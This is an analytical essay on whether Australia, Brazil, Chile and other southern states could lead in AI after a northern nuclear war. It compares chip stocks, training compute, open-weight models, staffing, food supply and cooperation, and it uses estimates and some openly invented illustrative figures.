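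DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips, and its technical report credits around 150 researchers and engineers. Australia could easily find 150 able people among its 14,540. They would have to learn on the job, starting with small runs and wasting computing time on mistakes in larger ones. This might take a year or two if the government freed them from other work.

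### Nationals abroad and stranded foreigners

A handful of experienced people could shorten that period a lot, as Florez's role in Latam-GPT suggests. But many southern specialists work in the northern companies, including Shane Legg, a New Zealander who co-founded Google DeepMind. After a war, most of these specialists would be in or near target cities with no flights home.

If 500 people from the less-affected states work on large training runs abroad, and 3% are visiting home on any given day, about 15 of them would be home when the war began. The 500 and the 3% are invented for illustration, but the real number could hardly be more than a few dozen. A crisis that built up over several weeks could bring back many more, particularly if governments offered them jobs and places for their families.

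The other source is foreign staff already in the region. Google has long had engineering offices in Sydney and in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. OpenAI and Anthropic have set up in Sydney, but these offices deal mainly with customers and governments, and few of their employees are likely to have trained a frontier model. The number of specialists would also depend on when the war began. In April 2026 thousands of AI researchers were in Rio de Janeiro for ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, and a war that week would have stranded more specialists there than any recruitment scheme could attract.

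These people would bring their knowledge but not their employers' model weights or code. They might have families in the north, and some would want to leave.

### What could the Melbourne site train?

The hardware is less of an obstacle than the shortage of experience. The compute available for a training run is:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so 35% of that peak is a reasonable assumption, a little below what Meta reported for Llama 3. With 46,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

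46,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The table compares this with known models. The last column gives the time that each run would take at Melbourne.

| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Time on the Melbourne chips |
|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT (2026) | 1.3 × 10^23 | About 2 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 14 days |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 27 days |
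| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | About a year |

The Latam-GPT figure comes from the rule of thumb above, the Llama 3.1 figure was published by Meta, and the other three are Epoch AI's estimates. A 100-day run would use about seven times as much compute as GPT-4 and a little over a quarter as much as Grok 4.

The calculation assumes that the government can remove all other users from the chips, that every chip works on the same job and that the electricity never fails. It ignores chip wear, which would disable only a few per cent of the chips in 100 days at the rates seen in Meta's clusters. It also leaves out failed attempts and the experiments that developers run beforehand, which can use more compute than the final training. A team new to the work would probably need well over 100 days.

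The developers of the strongest closed models of 2026 have not published how much compute they used, but the size of their data centres suggests what is possible. By the same formula, the chips at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site could deliver about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. If one 360 MW building at Western Downs were finished before the war, it could deliver about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time, more than twice the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. Australia's prospects for training a leading model therefore depend heavily on whether that campus and the one in Sydney are working when the war starts.

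A model's quality also depends on training methods and data. Methods have improved so much since 2023 that a well-trained Melbourne model would probably be far better than GPT-4, and it might match the open models of 2025. But companies keep their best methods secret. In 2025 the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models released no training code, and only four released theirs as open source. Australia would also need the training text. Fifteen trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which is cheap to store, but someone would have to copy the text while the internet still worked.

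Other states have much less hardware for a single training run. The 2026 Latin American index counted 17,330 AI-capable chips in the clusters it examined. Brazil had 87.7% of them, or about 15,200, and Chile had 2.1%, or about 360. The newspaper reports do not give the chip models. If the chips averaged a fifth of an H100, Brazil's would equal about 3,000 H100s and could deliver 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, somewhat less than half of the total used to train GPT-4. But they are in separate clusters, so no one could use them all for one training run.

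### Starting from open-weight models

Any southern team would do better to start with the best model someone else has already trained. That would be an open-weight model unless its government had a working copy of a closed one.

Open models are clearly behind the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its general index in September 2026. Xiaomi says that its open MiMo-V2.6-Pro scores 46.3, ahead of two other Chinese open models at 45 and 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so the seven-month American lead over China is a fair guess at the lag, though index points don't convert neatly into time. The gap to companies' unreleased internal models is wider.

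Seven months would still leave a refuge state with a very capable system. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary hard disk, so any university could keep a collection of models.

Running such a model takes more equipment, since all of the weights have to fit in the chips' fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a trillion-parameter model, about the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 from 2025, needs two servers of eight chips. The newer chips in Melbourne have 288 gigabytes each, so eight of them could hold the model with room to spare. The site's 18,400 chips could run about 2,300 copies, or about 770 copies of a model three times as large.

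If each of the 2,300 copies produced 5,000 tokens a second, Australia would have about 35,000 tokens a day per person, far more than it would need for advising farmers, diagnosing patients and writing software. Argentina's few hundred Intel chips could hold perhaps a dozen copies, if engineers could get the model to work on them, and Chile's 360 chips might hold up to 20.

Further training can improve an existing model a lot with little compute. Maritaca AI spent 3% or less of the original training budget on its Sabiá models, and the largest did about as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of 14 Portuguese tests. DeepSeek made R1 by training its V3 model to reason through problems, mainly by rewarding correct answers. The score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 39% to 80%. DeepSeek says this stage used 512 chips for less than two weeks and cost about US$294,000, not counting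 the training of V3 or the earlier experiments.

Gains like that may be harder to get now, because the companies that release open models already do most of this training themselves. A refuge state would be able to improve a model more in subjects that nobody had reason to cover before the war. But someone would have to collect the data first, and much of it would not exist until after the first bad harvest.

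### Could AI do the missing researchers' work?

At 50 tokens a second per agent, the Melbourne site could run more than 200,000 AI agents at once, many times the number of AI researchers in Australia. If the agents could do the research, the country's small number of experts would hardly matter.

The laboratories' own reports give this idea some support. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic also says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

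There are several reasons to discount these numbers. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and both companies gain from appearing ahead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers still choose what to work on.

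The best outside test had a similar result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. This suggests that other parts of the work soon limit output.

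Australia and Brazil lack the engineering skills for a large training run. AI systems could help, since engineering is the part they do best, but they are worse at judging whether a result is right, and a team that had never trained a large model would struggle to check their work. A wrong decision could waste months on the country's only large cluster.

The figures also come from closed models, and a refuge state would probably have only open ones. If open models are seven months behind, the best ones in August 2026 were about as good as Anthropic's early that year, when Claude led less than 1% of the company's research. The comparison is crude, because some of the rise since February came from staff learning to use the tools. Still, it suggests that after a war in 2026, AI agents would be good assistants to southern researchers but could not replace them. That could be different after a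 war in 2028 if AI progress continued until then.

### What each country could reach alone

The table assesses each country against the four meanings of leading. It assumes that the hardware survives, that nobody sends help and that the country stored open weights before the war. The judgements combine the figures above with those on hardware and do not come from any single source.

| Country | Run the best open models | Adapt them | Train past the pre-war frontier | Make AI chips |
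|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes, for the whole population | Yes | No with the Melbourne site; possible if Western Downs or the Sydney campus is finished | No |
| Brazil | Yes, probably for government and industry | Yes, and it has done so | No | No, but perhaps simple power devices |
| Chile | Yes, on a small scale | Yes, slowly, on its own chips | No | No |
| Argentina | Probably, on a small scale | Smaller models | No | No |
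| New Zealand | Probably, depending on chips in Auckland | Smaller models | No | No |
| Uruguay | A few copies at most | Smaller models | No | No |
| Iceland | Yes, if Nscale's chips arrive and Keflavík survives | Possibly, with very few specialists | No | No |

Chile's entry for adaptation takes into account the loss of Amazon's cloud. If Chile's 360 chips average a fifth of an H100's performance, repeating the training of Latam-GPT would take about two months instead of nine days. That would be slow but practical, and CENIA already has the people and the data.

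Iceland has the opposite problem. Its planned chips could deliver about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than GPT-4's training is estimated to have used. But a training run of that size would need a team about as large as DeepSeek's, and Iceland has fewer than 400,000 inhabitants.

Australia is the only one of these countries that might train a model better than the pre-war best. It would need at least one of the big campuses running, with the chips under Australian control, and people with experience. The government would also have to give the project electricity and engineers for a year or more while diesel was short. Even then, the new model would have to beat closed models whose training methods were never published.

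## Would the survivors lead, or would the damaged powers still be ahead?

Australia could train a model better than any built before the war and still not lead, if a damaged United States could train a better one. The comparison depends on usable compute, the computing capacity that each country can still power, staff and control after the war. Counting installed chips is not enough, because chips are useless without electricity and operators.

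### Counting the chips that still run

Let N be a northern power's stock of chips before the war and d the share that the war destroys. Let S be the southern stock, and let uN and uS be the shares of the surviving chips that each side can put to work. Assuming that the southern chips all survive, the south is ahead when:

S × uS > N × (1 − d) × uN

Solving for d gives the loss that the northern power must suffer before the south overtakes it:

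d > 1 − (S / N) × (uS / uN)

In an illustrative case, the north starts with thirty times as many chips as the south, the south can use 80% of its own, and the north can use only 20% of whatever survives. The north would then have to lose about 87% of its chips before it fell behind. If both sides could use the same share, it would have to lose about 97%.

Each u depends on several conditions. If 40% of the surviving northern chips had electricity, 60% of those had enough staff, and 80% of those had working software and spares, uN would be about 19%. I invented these percentages to illustrate how moderate problems can combine into a large loss. The southern share could also fall well below 80%, because a cloud company's Sydney servers might depend on control systems or encryption keys in Virginia.

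### The real ratio is much worse than thirty to one

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grew at that rate too, it would be around 47 million by late November 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) gives Epoch AI's count of more than 60 very large sites, finished or under construction in July, with about 12 million H100-equivalents between them. That is roughly 27% of deployed compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. The second estimate is loose because it includes unfinished sites, but 45 million is a reasonable working figure.

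The United States has about 32 million, or 72% of the total. Its share may be growing, since about 78% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026 went there, according to a Hindi explainer from the Indian news outlet ABP Live.

China's AI chips are harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of its total, but the smuggled number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached a total of about 2.8 million by two separate methods. That total includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, and it is meant to be right only within an order of magnitude. A tenth of the current world stock would be 4.5 million. The calculations below use 3 million for China.

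There are three possible values for Australia. The Melbourne site alone has 46,000. Adding a guess of 180,000 for the American cloud companies gives about 225,000. A likely upper limit is 450,000, which is 1% of the world total. McKinsey's *Australia’s AI moment* puts Australia's share higher, at about 1.8% of global compute. That figure seems to cover data centres of every kind, because McKinsey's 1.5 GW of Australian demand in 2025 is 1.7% of the 87 GW that the consultancy BCG gives for the world's data centres.

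The table shows the share of its chips that each power would have to lose before Australia had more usable compute. "Equal" means that both sides can use the same share of their surviving chips. In the other columns, Australia can use four or sixteen times the northern share, for example 80% against 20% or 5%.

| Australian stock | US, equal | US, 4 times | US, 16 times | China, equal | China, 4 times | China, 16 times |
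|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46,000 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 98% | 98% | 94% | 75% |
| 225,000 | 99.3% | 97% | 89% | 93% | 70% | None |
| 450,000 | 99% | 94% | 78% | 85% | 40% | None |

"None" means that Australia would be ahead even if every Chinese chip survived, because so few of them would be running.

For the United States, uncertainty about Australia's stock matters less than the share of northern chips in use. Raising Australia's stock tenfold, from the first row to the last, lowers the threshold by only five points in the middle column. Bombing would have to destroy nearly all American chips to put Australia ahead, and it is much easier to imagine the chips surviving in buildings without power.

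Liang's figures suggest that destruction alone would not put the survivors ahead. An attacker could hit all of the roughly 60 largest sites with a small part of its arsenal, but this would remove only about a quarter of the world's AI compute. The rest is spread over many smaller sites, some of them single halls in ordinary data centres, and planners are unlikely to target them all. Many would still burn because they are in target cities.

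### Three wars

After a regional war between India and Pakistan, the United States and China would still have all their chips and be able to run them. Australia might overtake India, but nothing else in the ranking would change.

Suppose a limited exchange between the great powers destroyed all of the largest sites, and all of them were American. This assumption favors the south by overstating American losses, since China has three of the sites and some are unfinished. The United States would still have about 20 million H100-equivalents. Even if it could run only half of them, it would have more than fifty times Australia's usable compute.

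The gap would probably widen afterwards. A war in Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips, but the United States would still have TSMC's Arizona plant and could try to restart production around it. China would have a harder time. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, and that Huawei, its main AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even so, China would make more new AI chips than any southern state could.

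Suppose the United States loses 70% of its chips in a full exchange, leaving 9.6 million. If Australia keeps 80% of its 225,000 chips running, it has 180,000 in use. The United States would fall behind only if it could run fewer than 2% of its surviving chips. If it lost 90% of its chips instead, that threshold would still be under 6%. Either way, it would need about 180,000 working chips to match Australia. At the density of the Melbourne site, these would need about 160 MW of IT power, which one mid-sized gas power station could supply.

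A nuclear winter caused by around 30 Tg of soot would probably not stop the United States from developing AI. By the Rutgers figures, the country would still have between 40% and two-thirds of its normal food supply, before allowing for bomb damage. Millions might starve if the country were disorganised, but a surviving government could still choose one region with gas, water and an intact data centre, and concentrate its effort there. If a full exchange produced little soot, that would therefore help southern living standards more than southern leadership in AI.

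China's break-even share is about 20% if it loses 70% of its chips. With food supplies down by 60% or more and its coastal cities destroyed, China could easily fall below that share. Australia therefore has a much better chance of overtaking China than of overtaking the United States.

If a war put 150 Tg of soot into the atmosphere, northern cities would face frozen water pipes as well as failed harvests. Jehn and his co-authors cite a study finding that frost during a nuclear winter would reach deep enough to damage most drinking-water systems north of 25°N. That area includes Russia, nearly all of the mainland United States and most of China. People would leave cities that had no water or food, including the workers who run power stations.

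Yet a data centre needs very few people. Feeding 200 technicians, guards and power workers at the ration the Rutgers team assumed would take about 40 tonnes of wheat a year, roughly two truckloads. A government with any grain left could keep one site going through the worst winter. Hunger would therefore put Australia ahead only if it left that government unable to hold the site, move fuel to it and stop starving people from taking the wheat. That could well happen after 150 Tg of soot but seems unlikely at 30 Tg.

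A single surviving data centre could decide whether the damaged powers stay ahead. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 near Memphis would need to run only about 12% of its chips to match Australia's 180,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than twice the capacity of the Melbourne site.

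### Rivals outside the war

Beating the damaged powers would not be enough if an undamaged country had more chips than Australia.

India is the most serious such rival. ABP Live puts India's share of global compute at 1.6%, which would be about 720,000 H100-equivalents, three times the middle estimate for Australia. India also has far more engineers. Its data-centre capacity in 2025, about 1.5 GW, was similar to Australia's, but ABP Live reports that it could reach 10 GW by 2030, while McKinsey forecasts 3.9 GW for Australia.

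If no warheads fell on India, Australia would lead it only if India could run fewer than a quarter of its chips. How many it could run depends on the monsoon. Jehn and his co-authors list the Asian monsoon regions among the places most at risk in a nuclear winter, and after the largest war the summer rains could fail for years. India grows most of its own food, so the end of trade would hurt it less than a failed harvest. If the government's granaries held 60 million tonnes of wheat and rice, they would feed 1.45 billion people for about ten weeks. India would probably be desperate after 150 Tg of soot, but after a milder war it might well be the leading AI power outside the north, provided that Pakistan also stayed out.

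Japan has the industry to repair and perhaps partly replace its computers. Jehn and his co-authors say it meets many of their criteria for resilience, as a democratic island with a large industrial base and fairly low inequality, but depends heavily on trade. It grows less than 40% of the calories its people eat. Japan is also under the American nuclear umbrella, and the scenario behind the 150 Tg figure includes strikes on it. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counts at least four data centres able to support advanced AI work in Japan and at least five in India, so both countries have more than one site that could survive.

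The Gulf states have gas, money and large ambitions. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 GW of announced gigawatt-scale sites across the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea and Brazil. If a quarter of that were running when a war began, it would exceed everything forecast for Australia. But the Gulf monarchies import most of their food, get much of their drinking water from desalination plants that need imported parts, and host American bases. The fighting around Hormuz in 2026 showed how exposed they are, and Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis there could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

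Singapore has the same weakness in a purer form, since it has almost no farmland to fall back on.

Singapore and the six Gulf monarchies depend on imported food, which gives Australia something to bargain with. Boyd and Wilson estimate that Australia could feed about 85 million people beyond its own after the largest war, and these countries have about 66 million. Australia could offer grain in return for diesel, spare parts or time on their chips, though the Gulf's refineries would be worth more to Australia than the Gulf's chips. The trade would need ships, and trade with the Gulf would need the Strait of Hormuz to be open. Feeding all 66 million people would also leave little for Indonesia, which is much closer and would have its own food shortage.

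ITU adds that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. A Gulf government might therefore be in the same position as an Australian one, with a data centre full of chips but no way to reach the company that runs it.

### When the war happens

Planned southern data centres would help less than their size suggests, because the rest of the world is building too. According to Epoch AI, in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the AI chips it makes with Google, enough to fill more than forty data centres the size of the Melbourne site.

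If the whole Western Downs campus and OpenAI's Sydney site were full of chips as efficient as Melbourne's by late 2028, Australia would have about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. If the world stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the United States would have around 200 million. The American lead would shrink from about 140 to 1 today to about 85 to 1, and the United States would still be ahead after most of the wars described above.

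Forecasts for all types of data centre also give Australia a small share. McKinsey's forecast of 3.9 GW for Australia in 2030 is 1.7% of BCG's 233 GW for the world, the same share as in 2025. A report commissioned by the data-centre industry, described in w.media's *Australia could cut AI emissions by exporting compute, Mandala says* (2026), estimates that Australia could win another 1.9 to 2.9 GW of AI work from abroad. Even the top of that range would raise its share to only about 3%.

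Finishing the campuses would still increase Australia's absolute capability, because the country could then attempt a frontier-scale training run instead of only adapting other people's models.

The other date that matters is when AI systems can do most AI research. Before that point, skilled people set the pace of progress, and a smaller state might catch up if its researchers were working while the north's were looking for food. The time this takes depends on the difference in growth rates:

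years to catch up = ln(k) / (ln gS − ln gN)

Effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on them. If the north starts with ten times as much as the south and grows it by a factor of 1.5 each year, while the south triples its own, the south catches up in about 3.3 years. Those growth rates are invented, and tripling every year is ambitious for a country short of diesel.

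Once AI can do most of the research, the speed of progress depends on the number of chips running AI researchers. The side with more usable compute then improves faster, so an early lead grows instead of shrinking. A northern remnant with one large cluster and its company's best private model would gain most, since it would no longer need the hundreds of specialists it had lost. Automation would also ease Australia's shortage of experts, but only as far as its chips allowed. The south therefore has a better chance of catching up if the war comes before AI can do most of the research, while in a later war the first few months are decisive.

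### Would a government spend anything on AI?

A government facing a nuclear winter would urgently need all its engineers and diesel to plant wheat, keep hospitals supplied, and deal with refugees and possibly hostile ships. It would also need to ration fuel. Ministers would struggle to defend a programme to build the world's best AI model while families queued for bread. Jehn and his co-authors name rationing and systems for setting priorities among the measures that resilience may require, and electricity and skilled staff would be among the first things to ration.

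AI could help with those tasks, though, including converting factories. The same review describes how paper mills, breweries and biorefineries could switch to producing food, and how countries with a chemical industry could grow edible microbes on methane, which Australia has in abundance. According to the review, success depends on existing engineering designs, fast construction methods and good organisation. A model could adapt those designs to a particular plant, write operating procedures, and answer questions from technicians who have never grown microbes. It could also help doctors cope with a shortage of specialists, and help plan freight when fuel was scarce.

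Nobody has tested AI under these conditions, and the benefits might be modest. For example, better advice about when to plough would be little use to a farmer who has run out of diesel.

But running existing models takes so few resources that even small benefits would justify it. The Melbourne site uses very little of Australia's electricity, and a few dozen to a few hundred people could keep it going, so shutting it down would free almost nothing for food production. The government would first have to take control of private machines, since it has few of its own. International Business Times Australia's *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* reports that local researchers often wait months for time on public clusters.

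Training a frontier model could occupy most of Australia's best computer engineers for a year or more and, at the scale of Western Downs, take a large share of Queensland's electricity. Any benefit would come late, if at all. A government that saw AI as a tool for recovery would probably run open models and adapt them to farming and medicine rather than train its own. That would be sensible, but it would leave the lead to a country more determined to have it.

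Damaged powers have sometimes pursued strategic technology despite severe hardship at home. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after a war that killed about 27 million of its people. It had kept the programme going through the famine of 1946–47, which killed more than a million. Stalin could ignore public opinion more easily than an Australian prime minister could. A surviving Russian, Chinese or American leadership that blamed the war on losing an AI race might give AI the same priority. The Soviet case is a limited guide, because the country still had harvests, factories in the Urals and trade with its neighbours.

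### Pooling southern resources

Southern states would gain a good deal by working together, but little of the gain would be in chips. The publicly counted AI chips in Brazil and Chile would together add only about 7% to the Melbourne site's total.

Brazil and Argentina could also supply fuel, and Brazil could supply electrical transformers, both of which Australia lacks. Adding Brazil's AI specialists to Australia's would nearly double the number available. The work could be divided fairly naturally, with the largest training runs in Australia, smaller projects to adapt the models in South America, and each country running its own copies.

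The practical difficulties are manageable. Most internet traffic between South America and Australia now passes through the United States, but a planned cable from Valparaíso to Sydney would provide a direct route if it were working before the war. Without a cable, partners could exchange updated models every few months on disks carried by ship or aircraft.

Politics would be harder, because Australia would control nearly all of the chips, and Brazil, with about eight times as many people, might not accept a junior role. Food could also divide the partners. Jehn and his co-authors warn that export bans can spread from one trading partner to the next, and recommend strong regional trade networks to limit dependence on distant suppliers. The partners would therefore need a pact on grain and fuel first, and AI cooperation could follow if that pact held.

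They also suggest that Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand would do better if they worked with Northern Hemisphere countries on moving crops, since northern farmers already grow varieties bred for cold. The south would need some northern seeds and plant breeders, so cutting itself off to protect an AI lead would do it more harm than good.

### Owners who move south

The most capable AI organisation in Australia after a war might be American.

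*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between where a company is headquartered and where its work takes place. Companies based in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in the report's map of the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities happens on Swiss soil. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov say that neither kind of connection alone gives a government control. Australia would look more like Vietnam if the planned campuses were built, because foreign companies' models would be running on its land.

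A war would weaken an American company's control over a data centre in Australia. In peacetime the company can rely on Australian courts and threaten to withhold new chips. After a war it would have no new chips to withhold, and Australian police could enter the data centre. The company would still have its encryption keys, its private models and the people who understood them. If those people had reached Sydney before the war, their knowledge would give them considerable bargaining power.

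Some AI engineers might already be in the surviving countries. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia's chance to shape AI's future* argues that engineers move to countries where major companies do frontier research, and notes that the Australian government's data-centre principles, published in March, prioritise projects that provide access to compute. It also expects chips to be scarce for several years, so that AI data centres built in Australia would displace others elsewhere. The article makes this point about emissions, but it also means that installing chips in Queensland would leave fewer for places like Texas. However, Anthropic does not plan to train its models in Queensland, which would leave the most valuable staff in the Northern Hemisphere.

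Northern governments could move as well. When Germany invaded Norway in 1940, the Norwegian government requisitioned the merchant ships that were out of German reach and ran about 1,000 of them from London. The fleet paid for the government in exile and gave it influence with Britain, which badly needed the ships. An American government that had lost Washington could make a similar claim to American chips in Sydney and Melbourne, and Australia would have good reasons to agree. It would want American engineers, and it could not easily refuse an ally whose submarines would probably still be at sea with nuclear missiles.

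Such an arrangement might produce the best AI in the world on Australian soil. Whether that counts as Australian leadership depends on who decides what the system is for. A joint programme with a written agreement on access would count at least partly, but a campus run by an exiled company under American military protection would not.

### How strong is the case for the south?

The best argument for southern leadership is that advanced AI needs a whole working society. Power stations need fuel and crews, crews need food and water, and everyone needs a government that can protect a site for years. After a full exchange and a severe winter, Australia would have all of these, and the United States and China might have none. Without them, chips in Virginia would sit unused. Water, cold and looting would also ruin unattended equipment, so the south's advantage would grow over time.

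Leadership would go to the country with the best surviving site, even if that country had lost most of its society. The United States could abandon nearly all of its chips and still beat Australia with the rest. Idle chips also wear out slowly in a dry building, so an American government that recovered after five years might restart hundreds of thousands of them, while Australia's chips would have been running and failing the whole time.

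The best argument against southern leadership is that the south would start so far behind. By most estimates, Australia has less than 1% of the American stock of AI chips. It cannot make its own, and few people there have trained a large model. The United States would also hold the best private models. An undamaged India might have more chips than Australia, and American owners or an exiled American government might control much of Australia's stock. Australia would have to overcome all of these obstacles to lead in the full sense.

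But that argument holds only if someone in the north is still coordinating the effort. If the United States broke into rival regions, one might have the chips, another the gas and a third the engineers, and none might be able to run a large cluster. No modern industrial state has lost its capital, most of its large cities and several harvests at once, so history is a poor guide to how likely a breakup is. At 150 Tg, it seems likely enough that the south would have a real chance of leading. At 30 Tg or less, the United States would more likely keep enough order to run the one good site it would need to stay ahead.
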